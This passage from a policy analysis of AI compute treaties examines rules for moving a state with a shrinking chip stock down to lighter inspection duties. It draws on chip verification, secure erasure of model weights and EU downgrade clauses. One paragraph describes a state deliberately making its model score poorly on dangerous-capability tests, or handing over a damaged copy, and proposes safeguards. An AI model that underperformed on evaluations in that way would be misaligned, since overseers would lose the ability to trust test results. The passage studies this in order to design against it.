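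This makes State S's margin of 1,585 chips look thin. If inspectors cannot exclude a hidden site of 10,000 chips, they can be sure that State S is below the line only when its registered stock is below 90,000, which at a 10% loss rate happens after five years instead of four. If they cannot exclude 50,000, State S has to wait eleven years. If they cannot exclude 100,000, even a registered stock of zero would not prove that State S is below the line.

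Allowing for the worst case in this way is probably too harsh on State S. It spent years in the heavy tier, so inspectors would have registered most of its chips before any of them failed, and a new hidden site would need new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip enters the register, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. But chip smuggling into China shows that the world is far from meeting that condition, and a state under export controls has more reason than others to buy from smugglers. Inspectors can therefore be more confident about a long-standing member whose chips wore out than about one that was trying hard to replace them.

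### What a proof of erasure proves

State S might offer to delete its old model, because the weights could be dangerous even after most of its chips had gone. Computer scientists have a method for showing that a machine has deleted something, called a proof of secure erasure. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small devices such as sensors. In its simplest form it has three steps:

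1. The inspector sends the device random data exactly as long as its entire memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites everything that was there.
3. The device sends the data back, and the inspector compares it with the original.

Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can return all of it only if it has stored all of it, which leaves no room for the old contents. If the operator secretly kept k bits of the weights, the device would lack k bits of the random data, and the operator would have a 1 in 2^k chance of guessing them. For 100 bits, a tiny part of a trillion-weight model, the chance is about 1 in 10^30. To save time, the device can return a short fingerprint of the data, calculated with a key that the inspector sends after the random data.

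The proof works only if the inspector knows how much memory the device has and has cut it off from other computers, which could otherwise hold the random data for it. Both are harder with a large server than with a sensor, because a server has disks and several kinds of memory. Still, filling a server with 30 terabytes of storage takes only 50 minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, and inspectors could fill many servers at once.

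All of this shows only that one device no longer holds the weights. State S had enough chips for more than 9,000 copies of its model, and there would also be backups and perhaps a copy on an engineer's portable drive. Inspectors cannot run the test on a drive they don't know about, and they might not recognise the model if they found it, since a well-encrypted file looks like random data.

The South African audit could test for completeness because uranium is conserved, so a gap between what went into the plant and what came out pointed to missing material. Weights can't be checked this way because copying a file uses up nothing. Even perfect records of State S's data centres would show no gap if someone had made a copy outside them.

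Libya offers a closer parallel than South Africa. When it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the governments involved were surprised to learn that it had received drawings and instructions for a bomb from Pakistan. According to Kelley, two inspectors with the right security clearance studied the documents and then searched the country for the ability to build the bomb. This was sensible because anyone could have copied the documents. It would work less well for a model, because the equipment needed to run one is much smaller than a bomb factory. Two servers are enough for State S's model, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that nobody would find them from the air.

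Encryption could change this, but only if developers set it up before training starts. If a model's weights only ever existed in encrypted form outside a set of secure chips, and the key never left those chips, then destroying the key would make every copy useless. Inspectors would have to check the few chips that held the key instead of every drive in the country. Nvidia's H100 can already process encrypted data in a protected area. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the current versions of this protection do not support work spread over many chips, which is how developers train and usually run large models. Attackers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. State S trained its model without this encryption, so no one can now show that an unencrypted copy never left the building.

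If State S had published its model's weights, erasing them would be pointless, since nobody can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

### Know-how

Inspectors cannot examine what an engineer remembers. A state can prove that it has a skill by using it, but failing to train a good model does not prove that the skill is gone, since the state could fail on purpose.

Inspectors can see some outward signs, such as where a country's AI engineers work and how many have emigrated. Scher and colleagues would check their proposed limits on AI research through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much weaker verification than they propose for chips. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA short-notice access to nuclear sites and lets it ask about nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, but even it exempts theoretical and basic scientific work from those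 questions.

Emigration can also spread a skill without removing it. The Carnegie Endowment considered South Africa's former weapons scientists a proliferation risk in 2004, more than a decade after the last bomb, and cited reports that some were working in the Middle East. If half of State S's AI engineers emigrated, its capability might fall, but just as many people would know how to train its model. The other parties would learn more from a duty to report departures than from any attempt to measure what the remaining engineers could do.

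The inspectors in Iraq settled for monitoring the places where knowledge would turn into weapons. For AI, those places are large clusters, so evidence about a state's know-how is only as good as the evidence about its chips. Monitoring clusters works for detecting the training of a new frontier model but badly for detecting improvements to an old one, which State S could make on a few servers. A treaty could cover such improvements only with residual duties.

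The confidence levels below are judgements based on the cases and papers in this section, because nobody has yet tested these methods on a state that wanted a downgrade.

| What State S claims | How others could check it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registered chips have failed | Test a random sample, then watch the shredding | High |
| Registered chips have gone abroad | Find them on the buyer's register or by location checks | High if the buyer's country belongs to the treaty, otherwise low |
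| It has no hidden site of 100,000 chips | Satellite images, electricity data and sales records | Fairly high, even against active concealment |
| It has no hidden site of 10,000 chips | The same, with informants | Moderate, and low against active concealment |
| It has no hidden site of 1,000 chips or fewer | Mainly informants and sales records | Low |
| A particular server no longer holds the weights | Proof of secure erasure | High |
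| No copy of the weights exists anywhere | No method, unless the weights were encrypted from the start | Very low |
| Many of its engineers have left | Employment records and interviews | Moderate |
| It no longer knows how to train such a model | No method | None |

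## Rules for moving a state down a tier

Inspectors can count State S's chips fairly well, but they cannot show that every copy of its old model is gone. A downgrade rule has to cover both the chips and the model copies. In the examples below, State S loses 10% of its chips a year. Without imports, its stock falls below 100,000 H100-equivalents shortly before the end of the fourth year. The heavy tier includes all the duties in current proposals. The lighter tier is assumed to require only that a state report its total chips each year and allow inspectors to visit to check that total.

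### The rules as procedures

Under the one-way rule, officials would do the following:

1. Look up the highest chip count that inspectors have ever confirmed for the state.
2. Check whether that count reached 100,000.
3. If it did, keep the state in the heavy tier.

State S's highest count stays at 150,000 chips permanently, though only 18,236 still work after 20 years. If it started with 15 sites of 10,000 chips, it could move the working chips into two of them and leave 13 empty, but inspectors would still have to be ready to visit all 15. At the illustrative price of $100 million a year, the heavy duties would cost about $5,500 per working chip, up from about $670 at the start. The total would fall somewhat as halls closed, but a permanent inspectorate has a minimum size. The old weights might also be on a portable drive, which inspectors would not find by walking through a data centre.

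Officials applying automatic return need only the latest count:

1. Read the number of working chips from the register.
2. Check whether it is below 100,000.
3. If it is, move the state to the lighter tier the same day.

After four years the register shows 98,415 chips, and State S moves down a tier. It can still run 6,150 copies of its old model and complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Its duty to guard the model's weights ends with the other duties of the higher tier, although the weights are as useful to a thief as they were the day before. The rule also lets a state temporarily reduce its chip count to escape its duties, which a permanent tier would prevent.

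A conditional downgrade takes more work:

1. Collect the state's chip counts for the past year, a list of the frontier models it has trained, and any unresolved breaches of the treaty.
2. Take each heavy duty in turn and check whether the state has met the condition for ending it.
3. End the duties whose conditions the state has met, and keep the others as residual duties.
4. Move the state to the lighter tier once the duties that depend on its chips have ended, and review the residual duties every year.

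The second step is the weak point because somebody has to decide whether an old model still matters, whether a hidden site is plausible and whether a state has corrected a breach. State S can dispute each of these decisions, and so can a rival that likes having inspectors there. Finke expects the same trouble when parties relax a whole treaty. Companies with money at stake would try to meet the condition for relaxing it regardless of its purpose, while others might spend resources on keeping the restrictions after they stop being useful.

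Finke judges such conditions partly by how accurately they capture the real level of risk and how easily they can be verified, and finds that more of one usually means less of the other. The same trade-off applies here. The one-way rule needs no checks after a state graduates, but it doesn't reflect later changes. Automatic return requires a count of the state's computing power, which leaves out model weights. A conditional downgrade can take both computing power and weights into account, but it leads to more disputes.

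### Downgrade clauses in EU law

European Union laws that sort online services and AI models into tiers are the closest existing example of a downgrade rule, because they include rules for leaving the stricter tiers. However, these laws bind companies rather than states, and a court can settle disputes about them. The parties to an AI treaty might not accept a court in that role.

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services. Under Article 33, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission "shall terminate the designation" if a service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. Designation is much quicker. The shopping site Shein reported 108 million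 users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later, according to the Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

By November 2025 the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, for the pornographic video site Stripchat. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content* explains that Stripchat asked the Commission to end its designation, and that the Commission checked its user numbers before agreeing on 27 May 2025. The heavy duties ended four months later, the same time a newly designated service has to start complying. Stripchat still had to meet the duties that bind all platforms, including the protection of minors. The Cypriot broadcasting regulator took over supervision, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens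 proceedings against pornographic platforms*.

After the downgrade, Stripchat still faced regulatory action over its past. On the day the Commission ended the designation, it also opened proceedings against Stripchat and three other pornographic sites. Its preliminary findings in March 2026, six months after Stripchat's heavy duties ended, included that all four had assessed the risks to minors too superficially (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). The Commission had also set a supervisory fee for the site in November 2025, and the operator, Technius, sued over it in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Technius filed lawsuit over supervisory fee applicable to Stripchat*).

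Technius also wants the court to annul the original designation, arguing that new user data show the site never belonged in the top category (Brandstätter 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 has intervened on the Commission's side, arguing in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any attempt to avoid designation. So even a numerical test with a mandatory result has led to lawsuits about who counted, when, and who pays.

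The Digital Markets Act leaves more to judgement. It covers "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses must go through to reach customers. Article 4, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)*, lets the European Commission change or repeal a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or if it relied on incorrect information. The Commission must also review every gatekeeper at least every three years. In 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace from the list of gatekeeper services. A year later the EU's General Court annulled the original designation because the Commission had not justified it adequately, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in a blow to the European Commission* (2026).

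The court considered only the facts and the law as they stood when the Commission made its decision, as PwC's *Digital Markets Act* explains, whereas a repeal can rest on what has happened since. An AI treaty needs the same distinction. Suppose inspectors credited a state with 105,000 chips and later found that 10,000 of them had burnt out before the count. That state should leave the heavy tier without a waiting period, because it never belonged there. State S did belong there, so it should have to meet the conditions.

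The EU's AI Act, which places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", comes closest in subject. A model can enter this category by using more than 10^25 FLOP in training or by being designated by the Commission on other grounds. Article 52(5), as published on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, lets the developer of a designated model request a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission can choose whether to reassess the model. If it keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

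This route is open only to models that the Commission designated itself. A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold can argue that the model is harmless when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 gives it no later chance. This has some logic, because the amount of compute used to train a model is fixed, but the danger the model poses can shrink. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be ordinary a few years later, and the law would still class it with the riskiest unless the Commission changed the threshold or found another way to release it. The same approach would keep State S's duties on its weights in place long after better models were free to download.

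No model is publicly known to have left the category through Article 52(5). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so there has been little time for a case to arise.

### Which duties follow chips and which follow models

When a service or model leaves the heavier category under these EU laws, all its heavier duties end together. That works for Stripchat because the extra risk came from its large audience, which it no longer has. State S's chips can fail while its model remains, so a conditional downgrade works better if each duty has its own condition for ending. The conditions below are one possible design.

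| Duty | What it follows | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly chip register and permanent inspectorate | Total chips | Every quarterly count for one year is below 90,000, then four months' notice |
| Inspections of a site | Chips at that site | The chips have gone, along with the power and cooling equipment if the state can buy new chips |
| Limit on training runs | Size of the run | None, since it can apply in every tier |
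| Security of weights | Each model | A public model matches it on every agreed test |
| Incident reports | Models in use | The state no longer runs any model whose weights it must guard |
| Reports on departing engineers | Know-how | A fixed date, since no test exists |
| Contribution to the budget | National income | Officials recalculate it every year |

The register condition uses 90,000 instead of 100,000 to allow for a hidden site of 10,000 chips. State S's count first drops below 90,000 after five years. With the one-year period and the notice, State S moves down a tier six years and four months after its imports stopped. If it lost a third of its chips a year, the same steps would take under three years.

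The margin can put two states with the same hardware in different tiers. If smuggled chips kept State S at 95,000, it would stay in the heavy tier indefinitely, while a neighbour that had always had 95,000 would never have entered it. This is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone. The main justification is that a single line would move State S up and down with every late shipment. A treaty could soften the result by letting a state qualify for the lighter tier after five years of counts between 90,000 and 100,000, if inspectors had found no sign of hidden chips.

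Site inspections can end much earlier than the register. If State S moves its surviving chips into fewer buildings, inspectors can stop visiting an emptied hall within months, even in the second or third year. This removes most of the waste that makes the one-way rule look absurd, while State S keeps every duty that still matters.

There is no good point at which to lift the limit on training runs, so it is simpler to write it into every tier than to argue about when it should end. About 3,200 chips running at full speed for a year can reach 10^26 FLOP, and at a 10% loss rate State S would have more chips than that for 36 years. Better training methods would make smaller runs worrying long before then. A state that cannot reach the limit loses almost nothing by accepting it.

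The treaty's staff could apply the chip conditions without a vote, much as the WTO's Doha rule puts countries back on the list based on income figures alone. The condition on weights needs expert judgement. Finke warns that governments may refuse to follow a panel that estimates the overall danger from AI, because each government weighs the risks differently, and suggests asking experts more specific questions. For State S, the panel could be asked whether a public model matches the state's old one. If the panel missed its deadline, the duty to guard the weights would continue, because a few more months of guarding files would burden State S much less than lifting the duty by mistake could harm everyone else.

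### An end date for duties on weights

A treaty could end the duty to guard a model once anyone can download one that does at least as well on every test in an agreed list. The list has to focus on dangerous skills, and averaging the scores would be a mistake. In an invented example, State S's old model scores 60 for general reasoning, 40 for finding security flaws and 55 for dangerous biology, while the best public model scores 70, 45 and 50. The public model has a higher average, but State S's model is still better at dangerous biology, so the duty stays.

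If public models stay about six months behind the frontier, the duty on State S's old model ends long before any duty on chips. But if a treaty caps training runs and bans publishing powerful models, the duty on the old model could last as long as the cap.

| Years without imports | Working chips | One-way rule | Automatic return | Conditional downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98,415 | Heavy tier | Lighter tier | Heavy tier, with no inspections of emptied sites |
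| 5 | 88,574 | Heavy tier | Lighter tier | Heavy tier, and the one-year period begins |
| 6 | 79,716 | Heavy tier | Lighter tier | The period ends, and State S moves down four months later |
| 20 | 18,236 | Heavy tier | Lighter tier | Lighter tier, plus duties on any model without a public match |

The tests are the weakest part of this design. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can shift a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI safety institute has said such tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also report Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The panel needs to know only whether State S's model offers anything beyond the public model, which is a lower bar than certifying it as safe. Still, the panel should repeat the tests with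 different prompts and require a clear lead for the public model.

State S has a reason to make its old model look weak, since a low score ends the duty sooner. It could hand over a damaged copy or train the model to do badly on the tests. One safeguard is to use scores from the model's release, when its developer wanted to impress customers. Another is to let independent testers retrain the model before they test it, although State S may not want to give foreigners that much access to its weights. Secret military models have no published scores, so the panel would depend almost entirely on access to the models themselves.

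A carelessly written clause would also reward a state for publishing its model. State S could put its weights online, declare that a public model now matched its own, and immediately be free of the duty. The treaty would have to make unauthorised publication a breach and exclude any model that the state itself had released or leaked. Since published weights could not be retrieved, the penalty would have to fall on something else, such as access to chips.

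Models trained on private data need a separate rule because public models may never match them. The parties could drop the automatic ending for these models and have the panel review each one every few years.

A fixed term would avoid all this testing, and Finke calls the verifiability of a time limit trivially high. Under a five-year term, however, State S would have to guard an outdated file for about four and a half years if public models kept improving, and the duty would end too early if a cap stopped frontier models from improving. A sensible compromise is to end the duty when a public model catches up, with a review after five years if none has.

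The duty also has to cover new models. In its fourth year without imports, State S can still complete a 10^26 FLOP run, using better methods than before. If the end date applied only to the model that put State S in the heavy tier, its latest and most capable model would be unprotected. Each model therefore needs its own end date, including any that a state trains after moving down.

### Whether the cause should matter

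The best argument for ignoring the cause of a state's losses is that a state left with 98,415 chips can train the same model however it lost the others. Causes are also hard to separate. Russia has lost specialists, foreign cloud services, money and several data centres to different causes since 2022, and officials could argue for years over how to divide the blame. The World Bank let Zimbabwe have cheap loans again even though it blamed the government for the country's trouble.

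Those who think the cause of a state's loss of computing power should matter can reply that it is evidence of whether the chips are likely to come back and whether some of them never left.

A state that gives up chips voluntarily may deserve a shorter wait before moving down a tier. Safety negotiators should want such reductions, and shredding 51,000 working chips in front of inspectors is better evidence of a loss than a report that the chips have failed. But a state could fake a reduction by selling chips that its companies then lease back. The treaty could shorten the wait only for chips that inspectors have seen destroyed, and treat sold chips like any other loss.

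After a market collapse, a government may be unable to pay for its duties just as its companies are going bankrupt. That favours leniency, but the losses may reverse within months, so temporary help, like the World Bank's for short shocks, suits this case better than a quick downgrade. Other parties could pay for the inspectors for a year while the register stayed open.

Fairness is hardest to judge when a state loses computing power because of sanctions over an unrelated dispute. If the governments that stopped State S's chip imports also voted to keep its heavy duties, State S would have some reason to see the treaty as a weapon. Yet its rivals also need inspections more than before, partly because State S now has a reason to smuggle. The fairest rule is to apply the same conditions to every state and widen the margin when there is evidence of smuggling. With a margin of 50,000 chips, for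 example, the one-year period could not start until the eleventh year. That is a harsh wait, but State S could shorten it by opening its import records.

Sanctions for a breach of the AI treaty itself are the hardest case. Suppose State S secretly trained a forbidden model, and the other parties stopped selling it chips as punishment. Under automatic return, this punishment would eventually end inspections in S. That would conflict with the treaty-law principle that a state cannot rely on a change of circumstances caused by its own breach. A secret training run also casts doubt on the register, on which the chip conditions depend.

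The best counterargument is that a state with no way back to lighter duties has no reason to cooperate and may leave the treaty. Heavy duties would also last longest for a state that had already ignored some of them. With Stripchat, the Commission ended the designation because of the user numbers and opened a case about past conduct on the same day. That approach is attractive where outsiders can trust the count. In State S's case, a breach involving hidden chips or training would undermine the count, so the one-year period should start only after inspectors have accounted for the missing chips and examined the forbidden model. A late incident report or an unpaid contribution would not affect the count, so it should lead to a separate penalty without delaying the downgrade.

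An independent party would have to establish the breach. If the suppliers that imposed the sanctions could also decide when State S had made amends, they could block its move to a lower tier indefinitely.

### Going back up

Suppose other countries lift their sanctions after eight years, when State S has 64,570 chips and has been in the lighter tier for more than a year. If it then buys 30,000 chips, it will have 94,570 and stay in the lighter tier. If it buys 40,000, it will have 104,570 and should return to the heavy tier after a single count.

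That count may come too late if the lighter tier requires only a yearly total. The AI Act deals with a similar problem by making developers notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model *will* meet the threshold. A treaty could likewise make State S report a purchase when it signs the contract. Chip sellers in other member states could file the same information, which would expose any purchase State S failed to report.

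The main reason to make re-entry faster than first graduation is that a state could complete many large training runs during a long transition. A new member of the heavy tier has to pass laws, train staff and set up a register, so negotiators might give it a year. With 100,000 chips running at full speed, State S could finish about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP in that year, and about ten even in the four months that the Digital Services Act allows. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so a state could also build one before a long transition ended. State S has already passed the laws and filed the forms once, and inspectors know its sites. It could reasonably reopen its register and admit inspectors on the day it crosses the threshold, and have a few weeks to meet its other duties.

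The objection to a faster schedule for returning states is that it treats them worse than newcomers. A state that expected immediate duties might stay at 99,000 chips to avoid them, and its old inspectorate may have dispersed. Both points grow stronger with time. Most of the officials are probably still around after two years, but after fifteen State S is close to a newcomer. The parties could therefore apply the fast schedule only to states that return within a set period, perhaps five years after a downgrade, and the normal schedule after that. In exchange for the downgrade, State S would keep its laws and site records usable during that period, which costs far less than keeping inspectors at the sites.

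A state can also return to the heavy tier without buying chips, because the parties may change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to review compute thresholds at least once a year and another argument for doing so every couple of months. If the parties lowered the threshold from 100,000 to 60,000 chips, State S, with 64,570, would return to the heavy tier. Because it would have done nothing to cause this, it should get the full transition that newcomers get. Raising the threshold would release states that had lost no chips, and the duties on their weights should continue on the same terms as State S's.

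Frequent tier changes would make every state's position uncertain. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold only when the EU's population has moved by at least 5% from its 2020 level, and by late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million people. A similar buffer for compute would have to be much wider, because the world's stock of chips can grow by more than 5% in a few months.
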